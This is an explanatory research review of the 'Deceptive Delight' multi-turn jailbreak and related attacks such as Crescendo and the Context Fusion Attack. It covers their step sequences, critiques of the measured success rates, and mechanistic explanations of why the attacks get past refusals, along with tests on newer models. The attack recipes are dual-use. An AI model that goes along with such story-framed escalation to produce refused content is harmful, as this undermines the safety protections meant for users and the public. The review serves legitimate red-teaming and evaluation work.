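# Deceptive Delight: Unit 42's Multi-Turn Jailbreak of Language Models

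## Multi-turn jailbreaks in 2024 and the technique Unit 42 published

Deceptive Delight is a technique for getting a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. The user asks the model for a story that links one forbidden subject with harmless ones, then asks for more detail over one or two further messages. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the technique on 23 October 2024 in an article, *Deceptive Delight*. *Researchers Reveal ‘Deceptive Delight’ Method to Jailbreak AI Models* (Lakshmanan, 2024) covered it the same day and named the researchers as Jay Chen and Royce Lu. *Behind the Mask* (Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2025) cites the article under the same two names. Most readers will have met the technique through its average success rate of about 65% within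 three messages, which SC Media put in the headline of *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers*.

A language model learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of it, including plenty of material a developer would not want repeated. Developers therefore train the model further, on example conversations and on people's ratings of its replies. The part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests is called safety training. It changes what the model tends to say but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place, so an attacker can try to draw out harmful material.

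Many services add a content filter, a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Filters have to work fast to avoid a noticeable delay, and Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 points out that this makes them much less capable than the models they protect. Chen and Lu switched the filters off to study the models' own training.

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce content its safety training taught it to refuse. Most early jailbreaks fit into one message, such as an instruction to play a character without rules or a string of odd characters that a program had optimised against the model. Once such a message is known, developers can train a filter to recognise it. A multi-turn attack takes place over several turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply. At every turn the model receives the whole conversation so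 far, including its own replies, so an attacker can use earlier turns to change how the model interprets the next request.

### Multi-turn attacks before October 2024

The closest thing to a standard example of a multi-turn jailbreak was Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in April 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attack opens with a harmless general question related to a subject the model should refuse to help with. Each later message picks up something from the model's last reply and asks for slightly more. The researchers compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a large one. In a blog post that month, Microsoft admitted that its standard prompt filters could not at first detect the attack, because no single message in it is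 a threat.

The three researchers tried ten tasks by hand on seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3, with up to four attempts at each. They failed on one of the seventy combinations, and in two others an output filter caught the text after the model had written it. When a model refused, they usually edited the message and resent it, which removed the refusal from the conversation.

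They also automated the attack, with a limit of ten rounds per attempt. GPT-4 wrote the attacker's messages and served as the LLM judge, the language model that scores the replies of the model under test. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that count as successful jailbreaks under a stated rule. On 50 harmful requests from a standard collection, it averaged 56.2% against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. Over ten attempts at each request, the program succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 requests with GPT-4 and on all 50 with Gemini Pro.

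A small experiment in the Crescendo paper matters for Unit 42's later work. Russinovich and colleagues had the mild goal of getting LLaMA-2 70b, whose output probabilities anyone can read, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. Their successful sequence had three messages, which asked for general background, then narrower background, then the paragraph. They estimated how likely the model was to comply from the probability that its reply would begin with "Sure" rather than the "I" of "I cannot".

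- With all three messages in place, compliance on the last one was 99.9%.
- Without the first message, it fell to 17.3%.
- With all three, but with the word named in the last message where the original had only a pronoun, it fell below 1%.

This result comes from one model and one task. The second message had already mentioned the word by its usual euphemism, so a mention alone didn't make the attempt fail. The attempt failed when the final request named it. In the working version, the final request only referred to the model's own reply.

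The Context Fusion Attack, introduced in August 2024 by Sun, Zhang and colleagues at Xidian University and the 360 AI Security Lab, hides the restricted topic differently. *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles* describes a program that starts from the harmful request itself. The program picks out the words most likely to trigger a refusal, builds a few turns of conversation around them, and then sends the request with those words replaced by terms whose meaning depends on the conversation.

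They give the idea a simple formal shape. Write V(x) for how harmful a text x looks, τ for the level above which the model refuses, T for the original request, H for the conversation so far and p for the final message. The attack needs

V(p) < τ < V(T), while V(H + p) ≈ V(T).

The last message passes on its own, even though together with the conversation it amounts to the original request, which would not have passed. Sun and colleagues also assume that τ is more lenient inside a long conversation than at its start, because safety training data contain few long conversations. They call both ideas intuitions and did not measure either directly. On a hand-checked sample from the web version of GPT-4, their attack worked 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the best of the earlier methods they tried and 0% for asking directly. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it worked only about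 20% of the time, and on two other models one of the earlier methods scored higher under one of their two scoring schemes.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), also from August 2024, tested attacks by people. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, employed experienced red teamers, people who are asked to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red teamers tried to get versions of Llama 3 8B, each fitted with one of four recent defences, to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Each red teamer used an ordinary chat window and had up to 30 minutes per request. For comparison, the researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

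On the three defences where Li and colleagues could run both, the humans' success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than the pool's. Against the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, the humans reached 70.4%. CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing those two figures directly and urge caution about the human-machine comparison in general.

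The comparison calls for caution because the human and automated attacks differed in both who carried them out and how many turns they had. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn, but nobody had asked the red teamers to try with only one. A later experiment automated the multi-turn attacks too. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated Crescendo attacks were scored as successful 54.2% of the time against a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that acts on the model's internal activations. In earlier work, single-turn attacks on that defence had succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The researchers found that their automatic scorers were sometimes too generous, so 54.2% is probably too high, but the error would have to be very large to explain the gap.

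Splitting a fixed request across several turns does little on average to raise a jailbreak's success rate. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) wrote harmful requests in a simple word-substitution code and sent each one both whole and split into several messages. The success rates were nearly equal, at 21.0% whole and 24.1% split, but the two formats often succeeded on different requests. With Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split; with GPT-3.5 none did, and a third worked only whole. The large gains in the Crescendo and human studies came from attackers who could read each reply and adjust.

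All of these figures describe models of 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced several times over.

### The steps of Deceptive Delight

Unit 42's technique needs no adjusting. The attacker first chooses one restricted topic and some benign topics that safety training would not lead a model to refuse. Chen and Lu's examples of benign topics include weddings and graduation ceremonies. They settled on two per attempt because they found that adding more did not reliably help.

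In the first turn, the attacker asks for a single coherent story that connects R, a wedding and a graduation. The model has to invent the connections, and it can satisfy the request while saying almost nothing specific about R. R probably often gets a sentence or two in the plot, and the danger at this point is slight.

In the second turn, the attacker asks the model for more detail on each topic, giving the unsafe topic no more emphasis than the wedding or the graduation. According to Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, models often write unsafe content at this step while elaborating on the story.

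In an optional third turn, the attacker asks for more on R alone. This is the most direct request of the sequence and, taken by itself, the most suspicious, but by now R is part of a story the model has already told and expanded. Chen and Lu found that this turn usually made the output more relevant to R and more detailed.

Unit 42's explanation for why the model lets R through is that it has a limited "attention span" and overlooks the unsafe part of a mixed text. *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, by Xiao, Yang and colleagues, had already based an automated jailbreak on research into how easily irrelevant material distracts language models. Unit 42's version is much simpler. It requires no optimisation and no second model to write the messages, and a person could carry it out in any chat window.

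### How it differs from Crescendo

Both techniques lead the model through a conversation in which later requests build on its earlier replies, but they are less alike than this makes them seem. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 lists Crescendo and the Context Fusion Attack as related work.

Deceptive Delight names the restricted topic in the first message. A Crescendo attacker opens with a general question and approaches the topic gradually; in the swear-word experiment, the word first appeared in the second message. The Context Fusion Attack removes the telltale words. Chen and Lu leave the restricted topic in the message and change only what the user seems to want, which is a story. If their results are sound, a restricted topic only weakly triggers refusal when the message also asks for something else. The swear-word experiment is consistent with this. After some general background, the model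 almost always agreed to write a history of the word, but it almost always refused when the last message named the word and asked the model to use it.

The other difference is that Deceptive Delight's sequence is fixed. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) sorts multi-turn attacks by whether the attacker plans the messages beforehand or writes each one in response to the model. It puts the Context Fusion Attack in the first group and Crescendo in the second. Deceptive Delight belongs in the first group. The fixed sequence makes it easy for attackers and testers to repeat. But if the model declines to write the story, the attacker can only start again with different benign topics, whereas Crescendo includes a way around refusals.

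Unit 42 also claim that their technique reaches the same goal as other multi-turn jailbreaks in "significantly fewer conversational turns". They ran no side-by-side comparison and relied on what others had reported. The claim is fair for typical lengths, since automated Crescendo runs could go to ten rounds and Microsoft said that the attack usually succeeds in fewer than ten. SC Media cite a Pillar Security report from the same month that put the average for all kinds of jailbreaks in real use at five interactions. But Crescendo's swear-word sequence took three messages, as many as Deceptive Delight with its optional turn, so Crescendo can also be short when the target is easy. A firmer advantage of Unit 42's method is that the attacker knows the length in advance. An attacker using Crescendo finds it out along the way, and may have deleted several refusals from a conversation that looks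 short when finished.

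## Unit 42's October 2024 tests and what they measured

The 65% figure comes from tests on 40 restricted topics that Chen and Lu wrote by hand. The topics fall into six categories that AI providers commonly use: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and a broad one labelled "dangerous". For each topic, Chen and Lu built five test cases that varied the benign topics or their number, and they ran each case five times on each of eight models. That makes 1,000 attempts per model and 8,000 in all. Unit 42 did not name the models, to avoid giving a false impression of any provider, and says only that they included open-source and proprietary ones.

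Unit 42 ran the tests with content filters off, so the results don't show how often the technique would work on a commercial service. SC Media mentions that the filters were off, but ITPro's *This new AI jailbreaking technique lets hackers crack models* reports the 65% success rate without mentioning it.

An LLM judge scored each reply for harmfulness and quality, and an attempt counted as a success if both scores were at least 3. The quality score excludes replies that touch on the restricted topic without saying much about it. The article gives the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 0 to 5 in another. It probably starts at 0, because Chen and Lu also tried a threshold of 1, which every reply would have met on a scale starting at 1.

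### The results

When Chen and Lu sent the restricted topics to the models directly, 5.8% of attempts succeeded on average. With Deceptive Delight, the average was 64.6%. Rates for individual models ranged from 48% to 80.6%, according to SC Media, and the models that answered the direct requests more often also tended to be more vulnerable to the technique.

A baseline of 5.8% is reassuringly low. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues reviewed the 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier jailbreak evaluation, in which models had complied with 31% to 52% of the unmodified requests. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and getting a model to answer a request like that doesn't show that a jailbreak works. Chen and Lu checked beforehand that most models would refuse their topics, so their technique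 had real refusals to overcome.

They also averaged over the five repeats, where many studies count a request as broken if any one of several tries works. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With five tries, a baseline of 5.8% could rise to about 26%, and 64.6% would rise to more than 99%. Chouldechova and colleagues used many more tries with Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the earlier evaluation. They sent the 160 requests without any jailbreak, sampled 50 replies to each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. This effect did not contribute to Unit 42's figure. Chen and Lu do not say whether a success at the second turn still counts if the third turn fails. If it does, the technique had two chances and the baseline had one. But two direct tries could not have succeeded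 more than 11.6% of the time, so this can explain very little of the gap.

The third turn raised the average harmfulness score by 21% and the average quality score by 33%. On a scale that stops at 5, those are gains of at most 0.9 and 1.2 points. Gains of that size can still raise the success rate considerably, because a reply that moves from just under 3 to just over 3 becomes a success. A fourth turn brought no further gain, and both scores fell slightly with some models. Chen and Lu believe that by then the conversation contains so much unsafe text that the model's safety training is more likely to take effect, but they did not test this explanation.

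The success rate was 63.7% with one benign topic, 68.6% with two and 60.5% with three. Chen and Lu say the differences are not significant, but they recommend using two. The headline rate of 64.6% averages these versions, so it is slightly lower than the rate for the recommended one.

Unit 42 calls any estimate of the attack success rate (ASR) "inherently subjective" and repeats the calculation with thresholds from 1 to 5. The rates are highest at 1 and 2 and much lower at 5, so many of the successful replies fell short of the top mark on at least one score. The scoring rule also made a large difference in later work on newer models. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports 3,312 single-turn tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a success rate of 22.6% under a yes-or-no rule and 52.7% under a rule that gave partial credit for partial leaks. The rate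 at which Deceptive Delight produced something seriously dangerous is probably below 64.6%.

### How far to trust the judge

Chen and Lu used an LLM judge because there were too many replies for people to read. They cite two earlier projects to support this choice. The judge built for JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak test set, agreed with the correct labels 90.7% of the time. In Judge-Bench, a collection of tests for LLM judges, the model Chen and Lu picked had the highest correlation with human judges. Neither result shows how well that model scored these replies, which put the restricted topic in the same story as a wedding. Chen and Lu published the judge's instructions but did not name the model, and they report no comparison with human scores, though a few hundred replies would have been enough for one.

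Unit 42's next jailbreak study, *Bad Likert Judge* (December 2024), did compare its LLM evaluator's scores with scores that researchers gave a set of replies by hand. The evaluator identified 83% of the real successes, and 85% of the replies it labeled as successes were real ones.

A rule like Chen and Lu's has some direct support. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, also required a score of at least 3 on every scale, though its scales run higher than 5. Three people scored 50 replies from one model, and the LLM judge agreed with their majority verdict on 94% of them. In all three disagreements, the majority counted the reply as a success and the judge did not. The exact scores varied more than the verdicts.

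Larger tests of LLM judges are less encouraging. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) checked several combinations of judges against human labels on replies to single-turn jailbreaks. Even the combination they chose missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They note that jailbroken replies are harder to judge than ordinary ones, particularly when written as narratives, the only form Deceptive Delight produces.

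Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what such errors do to a success rate. Let α be the true rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The rate it reports will then be, on average,

M = tα + f(1 − α), so that α = (M − f) / (t − f).

With the error rates that Maple and colleagues found, a reported 64.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 58%. The Bad Likert Judge evaluator had a much lower false-alarm rate (f), which its published scores imply was about 13%. With that evaluator's error rates, the true rate would be about 74%. Neither set of error rates was measured on the October judge, but they suggest that the average could be off by several points in either direction.

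Judging errors are much less likely to account for the whole rise from the baseline, because the judge would have had to count more than 60% of the harmless stories as successful jailbreaks.

Comparisons between the eight models are less reliable, because a judge's accuracy can vary from model to model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, had people check two LLM judges on multi-turn jailbreaks of five models. A judge based on a small GPT model agreed with the human verdict on 91% of the conversations with one model but only 13% of those with another. Two newer judges that they added gave success rates that differed by about 30 points for two of the models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also found only moderate correlations between judges and warns against treating any single judge's success rate as ground truth. The gap between 48% and 80.6% is about as large as the disagreement between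 *MultiBreak*'s two newer judges, and some of it may come from differences in how the models write.

### How precise the average is

Eight thousand attempts sound like plenty. If each were an independent draw, the 95% margin of error on a rate p from n attempts would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which comes to about one percentage point. But the attempts are not independent. Each topic accounts for 200 of them (five test cases, five repeats, eight models), and a topic that one model will readily write about is probably easy with the others too. If the outcomes within a topic always agreed, there would in effect be only 40 attempts.

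The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per topic and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same topic. The last column of the table assumes an even spread of topics, about seven per category.

| ρ | Effective number of attempts | Margin on the 64.6% average | Margin on one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | ±1 point | ±3 points |
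| 0.2 | 196 | ±7 points | ±16 points |
| 1 | 40 | ±15 points | ±36 points |

Chen and Lu give no results by topic, so ρ is unknown. It can't be 1, because the models' success rates differed widely on the same topics, and it is very unlikely to be 0. The middle row is only an illustration, but a margin of several points seems more realistic than one point. The main result holds even in the bottom row, where the technique's rate could be as low as 50% and the baseline as high as 13%.

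These margins account only for the chance involved in sampling topics, but Chen and Lu did not choose their topics or the eight models at random. Because the models are anonymous, nobody else can repeat the test on them or find out whether their developers have since fixed the problem.

### Do models guard some topics better?

Sexual content and hate had the lowest success rates, harmfulness scores and quality scores. Violence, self-harm and "dangerous" scored high. Violence ranks first for most models in the article's text, but self-harm and "dangerous" rank highest in the description of the chart. Chen and Lu suggest that most models have stronger guardrails against sexual content and hate speech. They also warn that the pattern may reflect the topics they wrote and how the judge rated severity.

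Each category had about seven topics, so that warning deserves more weight than the suggestion. If ρ were 0.2, two categories could differ by 20 points just because of which topics were chosen.

The Bad Likert Judge study gives a better reason for doubt. Its technique asks the model to rate the harmfulness of other models' replies and then to write an example for each rating. The researchers tried it on six anonymous models, with 1,440 cases, and hate and sexual content were often among the easiest categories:

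- On Model 1, sexual content reached 88%, while indiscriminate weapons had the lowest rate, at 67%.
- On Model 3, hate reached 90%, level with malware for the highest rate.
- On Model 4, sexual content reached 90%, level with harassment for the highest rate.
- On Model 5, hate reached 93%, although the average over all categories was only 32%.

One exception was Model 2, where sexual content had the second-lowest rate, though it was still 75%. The models, topics and judge may all have differed from October's, so we can't tell from the two studies which of these changed the order. The studies do show that a low rate for hate under Deceptive Delight doesn't mean a model will resist other techniques. Unit 42 also writes that the October study "confirms" weak protection against harassment. That overstates the October article, which puts harassment in neither its high nor its low group.

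Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 24 requests in each of eleven categories, more than Unit 42 used. On direct requests, the categories ranked in nearly the reverse of Unit 42's order. The judges rated 20.3% of replies unsafe for sexual content and 17.7% for hate, compared with 3.7% for indiscriminate weapons and 1.6% for violent crimes. Under single-turn jailbreaks the differences mostly disappeared, and all eleven categories fell between 14.8% and 22.7%. Maple and colleagues reason that jailbreaks have the most refusals to undo in the categories that models refuse most reliably. The judges' error rates make the exact percentages doubtful, but the results don't support the idea that hate and sexual content are especially well guarded.

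Unit 42's results may have more to do with storytelling. A story about a violent event will usually contain some violence, but a story about a bigot need not be hateful, and a careful judge would give it a low score. Under the scoring rules that Maple and colleagues used, a narrative that describes hateful behaviour without endorsing it does not count as legitimising it. If so, a model that writes a mild story about hate hasn't refused anything, and the story's low score is little evidence about the model's safety training. Nobody has tested this explanation on Unit 42's replies.

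Judges also disagree more about some categories than others. For one model that Song and colleagues tested, two judges agreed 91% of the time on financial crime but only 22% on unlicensed legal or governance advice. So another judge might well have ranked Unit 42's categories differently.

### The missing comparisons

Chen and Lu tried no other jailbreak on their 40 topics, so their 64.6% success rate can't be compared with other researchers' published rates. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading such comparisons can be in *MT-JailBench*, where they reran five multi-turn techniques on the same 159 requests. Using the settings and judges chosen by each technique's developers, Foot-In-The-Door succeeded 93.1% of the time on Llama 3 8B and Crescendo 61.0%. When the team gave both techniques the same small number of tries and required three judges to agree on each success, Foot-In-The-Door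 fell to 22.6% and Crescendo to 45.9%.

Requiring the three judges to agree alone lowered the rates by 5 to 69 points. The techniques that had relied on a judge with a graded scale lost the least, 5 to 23 points. Unit 42's judge also used a graded scale, and its fixed sequence leaves little room for retries, so its 64.6% rate would probably fall less than most, but a 20-point drop would still bring it below 50%.

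Chen and Lu also didn't test a single message that asks for the harmful content in a story. Their baseline is a plain request, while their technique asks for a story, adds benign topics and takes several turns. The story alone might account for most of the difference in success rates. For Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, researchers attacked 17 chat products by hand in late 2024 and checked the replies themselves. Single messages that wrapped the harmful request in a story succeeded between 52.1% and 73.9% of the time, depending on the goal. On the safety goals, Crescendo succeeded 43.2% of the time and Bad Likert Judge 45.9%.

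The researchers didn't include Deceptive Delight in that test, and they used different prompts and targets, so the similarity to 64.6% could be a coincidence. Chen and Lu could have settled the question by testing a version with no benign topics. They varied the number of benign topics from one to three, and the success rate changed very little.

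## Tests since 2024: which models still fail, and why

In January 2025 Unit 42 tried Deceptive Delight on one of the larger distilled models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as described in *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*. A distilled model is a smaller model trained on the output of a larger one. The researchers used the three-turn version of the attack in two coding scenarios, one about breaking into a database and one about running commands on other machines in a network. The model wrote attack code in both, although Unit 42 describes the network script as only "semi-rudimentary".

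Unit 42 reports "significant bypass rates" but gives no rate for any technique. It also doesn't say how many attempts failed, or whether the model would have written the same code if asked directly. So the test shows that Deceptive Delight, with few changes to the prompts, also worked on a model released after the October study, but not how often it works. Unit 42 saw no reason to expect DeepSeek's web-hosted versions to behave differently, but reports no test of them.

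Nobody appears to have published a test of Deceptive Delight on a 2026 model. The best available evidence of how well it would work today comes from research on why such attacks work and on how newer models handle other multi-turn attacks.

### Does the model lose track of the restricted topic?

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 blames the jailbreak on a model's limited "attention span", meaning its capacity to process and retain context over a finite stretch of text. Taken literally, as a claim about capacity, this explanation can't be right. Even the smaller models of 2024 could take in several thousand words at once, while the attacker's messages are a few sentences each and the whole conversation is probably one or two thousand words. The model also retains the restricted topic, since it writes that topic into the plot in the first turn and expands on it in the second.

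A weaker version of the idea is more plausible. The model may have all the text available, but the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal may weaken because harmful words make up only a small part of the text. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, measured such an effect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They worked mainly with Qwen3-14B, an open model whose internal activations anyone can inspect.

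They first looked for a "refusal direction" by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they removed this direction, compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 91%. When they added it, compliance with harmless requests fell from 94% to 1%. The strength of the refusal signal at a given point is then

R = h · v,

where h is the model's activation at the last token of the input and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

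Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of harmless reasoning before the answer from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew, R fell for harmful requests, mostly in the model's later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. Between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the model's attention to the harmful part of the prompt also fell relative to the harmless part. Switching off some of the attention heads that showed this decline most clearly weakened R more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The researchers call the effect "refusal dilution", and they saw a similar fall in R in a second model, GPT-OSS-20B.

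Dilution therefore seems to be real, but it explains Deceptive Delight poorly. Zhao and colleagues did not test that attack, and their shortest condition, about 750 words of reasoning, is already comparable in length to much of a Deceptive Delight conversation. Unit 42's own results are a bigger problem for this explanation. If the amount of benign text were what weakened refusals, three benign topics should have worked better than one, and they did not.

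The third turn is also hard to explain this way, because it asks only about the restricted topic yet produced the most harmful replies. Chen and Lu attribute the fourth turn's results to the unsafe text that has built up by then, but this doesn't account for the third turn, because such text is already building up before it.

### How a conversation can make a harmful reply look harmless

Microsoft researchers, including two of the three who introduced Crescendo, gave a different explanation in July 2025. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, they argue that the conversation changes how the model represents its own harmful reply. They studied only Crescendo, so applying their explanation to Deceptive Delight is an inference.

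The researchers used Llama 3 8B and a version of it with circuit breakers, the defence that acts on internal activations. For each model, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and labels each token of a reply as harmful or benign. The training data came from 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges. On tokens held back from training, the probes were more than 99% accurate.

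The researchers then carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand. They kept the final, harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came with it. If k is the number of most recent turns that the model receives, the quantity of interest is

H(k) = harmful-labelled tokens in the final reply / all tokens in the final reply.

With k = 1, the model receives only the last message and the reply to it. H(k) tended to fall as k rose, and in four of the five conversations it dropped sharply when a second turn was included. The reply was identical each time, so the earlier turns caused the difference. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the harmful content, H rose considerably.

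They believe that no single Crescendo message looks harmful, so the model's activations stay in a region associated with ordinary requests. By the last turn, the model has all the context it needs to write the harmful reply, but it still represents that reply as benign.

Two further experiments tried to find out which part of the conversation matters:

- The researchers merged the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The probe readings barely changed, and the merged message generally still worked as a jailbreak. The division into turns therefore contributed very little. This isn't a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies.
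- They prevented the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies. In some conversations the harmful share rose, while in others it hardly changed, so the model's own words are sometimes part of the cause.

The same account would explain why circuit breakers, trained on single-turn examples, did much worse against Crescendo than against single-turn attacks. They lowered the average success rate of automated Crescendo attacks only from 64.2% to 54.2%. The one clear exception among the ten tasks was a drop from 55.6% to 7.1%.

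Five conversations with two closely related models are little evidence for a general theory. The researchers also trained the probes on single exchanges, so the probes may be detecting some other difference between those exchanges and a long conversation. They acknowledge that they can't be sure the probes capture how the model itself represents harm.

Deceptive Delight names the restricted topic at the start, so Microsoft's explanation applies only if the request for a story makes that topic look harmless. That is plausible, and it fits Unit 42's results better than dilution does. One benign topic is enough to make a story, and by the third turn the attacker is asking about a story the model has already written. In the DeepSeek test, one of the harmless topics was a setting where people legitimately write attack code, so it provided a reason for the code as well as distracting from it.

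Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by padding a direct request with unrelated harmless text as long as the story. The padding should work about as well as the story if dilution is the cause, but have little effect if context is. Nobody seems to have tried this with Deceptive Delight.

### Is it the story or the turns?

If dividing the request into turns matters so little, a single message that asks for a story might work nearly as well. In Unit 42's tests of 17 chat products, single-turn storytelling beat both multi-turn techniques. The gap was wide for malware, where storytelling reached 73.9%, compared with 56.7% for Bad Likert Judge and 52.5% for Crescendo. Role play, another single-turn method, came second overall with 48.5% to 69.9%.

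Unit 42 nevertheless concludes from average success rates that multi-turn strategies are generally more effective for safety violations. Across the safety goals, the two multi-turn techniques averaged 39.5% to 54.6%, and the six single-turn ones averaged 20.7% to 28.3%. But the single-turn group includes an old persona prompt that now works less than 10% of the time and a method for extracting training data that never worked on the safety goals. The multi-turn group contains only the two techniques the researchers had found most effective, and they warn that this choice may bias the comparison.

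The best single-message technique did better than the best multi-turn one. But this result depends on how well the researchers wrote their prompts, since they used only five prompts per strategy for each goal and repeated each one five times.

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with 537 successful conversations by the human red teamers whom Li and colleagues had employed. They put the user's messages from each conversation into one prompt, without the model's replies, using three fixed layouts.

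| Model | Original conversation | Single prompt, range over three layouts | Best of the three for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The headline gain of up to 17.5 percentage points comes from the last column, which compares three attempts with the single prompt to one with the conversation. With one layout at a time, the single prompt did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. Its average gain was about two points, even though it leaves out half of the conversation.

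In ten of the twelve comparisons, however, the conversations produced more replies with the maximum harmfulness score than the single prompt did. This matches Unit 42's finding that a third turn makes the output more detailed and more harmful.

Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *MultiBreak*. For the same harmful goals, scripted conversations succeeded more often than single prompts, and the margin grew with the number of turns. In one category, six-turn conversations were 44.8 points ahead.

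But the comparison is biased towards the conversations. Song and colleagues built their collection from conversations that had succeeded against a panel of models, while a separate program wrote the single prompts. The 44.8-point gap also comes from the five categories where single prompts did worst, and choosing them that way tends to exaggerate the difference. Some of the advantage may be real, but these figures can't show how much.

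*MT-JailBench* helps explain what attacks gain from multiple turns, although it has no single-turn comparison. Zhang and colleagues swapped parts among five multi-turn attacks and found that how the messages were written accounted for most of the variation in success. When every attack had the same limits and judges, Crescendo and X-Teaming, which write each message in response to the model's last reply, had the two highest success rates on all four models. Their rates on GPT-5 were 18.3% and 25.2%, compared with 7.6% to 11.3% for the three attacks that plan their messages in advance.

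Extra turns therefore seem to help mainly by letting the attacker adapt, which Deceptive Delight doesn't do. Its story is probably the main reason it gets past refusals, and the later turns mostly add detail.

### Multi-turn attacks on newer models

Models have become harder to attack in some respects. In the controlled comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Crescendo succeeded 67.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 18.3% on GPT-5. But in *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for the network equipment company Cisco and found very large differences between developers. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks that could adapt to its replies. Like Chen and Lu, they tested the models without the content filters of a finished product.

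| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A low single-turn rate doesn't guarantee a low multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 looked about as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often under multi-turn attack. All three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the gap between the columns does not measure the effect of extra turns alone.

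Newer and larger models were not always safer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a multi-turn rate of 16.20%, higher than its predecessor's, but each model was tested in fewer than 100 conversations, so the difference could be chance. GPT-5.4 Mini, at 12.18%, did much better than the full GPT-5.4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests.

Role play had the highest success rate of the five kinds of multi-turn attack, at 29.89% across the models, and Crescendo had the lowest, at 20.04%. Role play is closer to storytelling than Crescendo is, so its higher rate is some evidence that fictional framing still works on recent models.

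*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) used an attack whose methods are closer to Deceptive Delight's. The attack, Tempest, automatically runs several conversations at once and abandons the unpromising ones. Its strategies include fictional framing and mixing harmful requests with harmless items. It also makes far more attempts than Deceptive Delight, with up to six conversations of five turns for each request.

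Young tested ten models on 100 harmful requests each, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply got the maximum harm score. Six of the models failed on 96% to 100% of requests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 failed on 97%, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture but reasons before it answers, failed on 42%. With 100 requests, chance could move the lower figure by about ten points, far too little to explain the gap. The scoring is a weaker point, because the same DeepSeek model wrote the attacks and judged the replies. A second judge agreed with it on 78.8% of a sample.

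Young attributes the difference to reasoning, but Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model, so the extra training may account for part of it. The Grok comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because Conley and Chang changed only one setting. Reasoning also cut the success rate by about half in that comparison.

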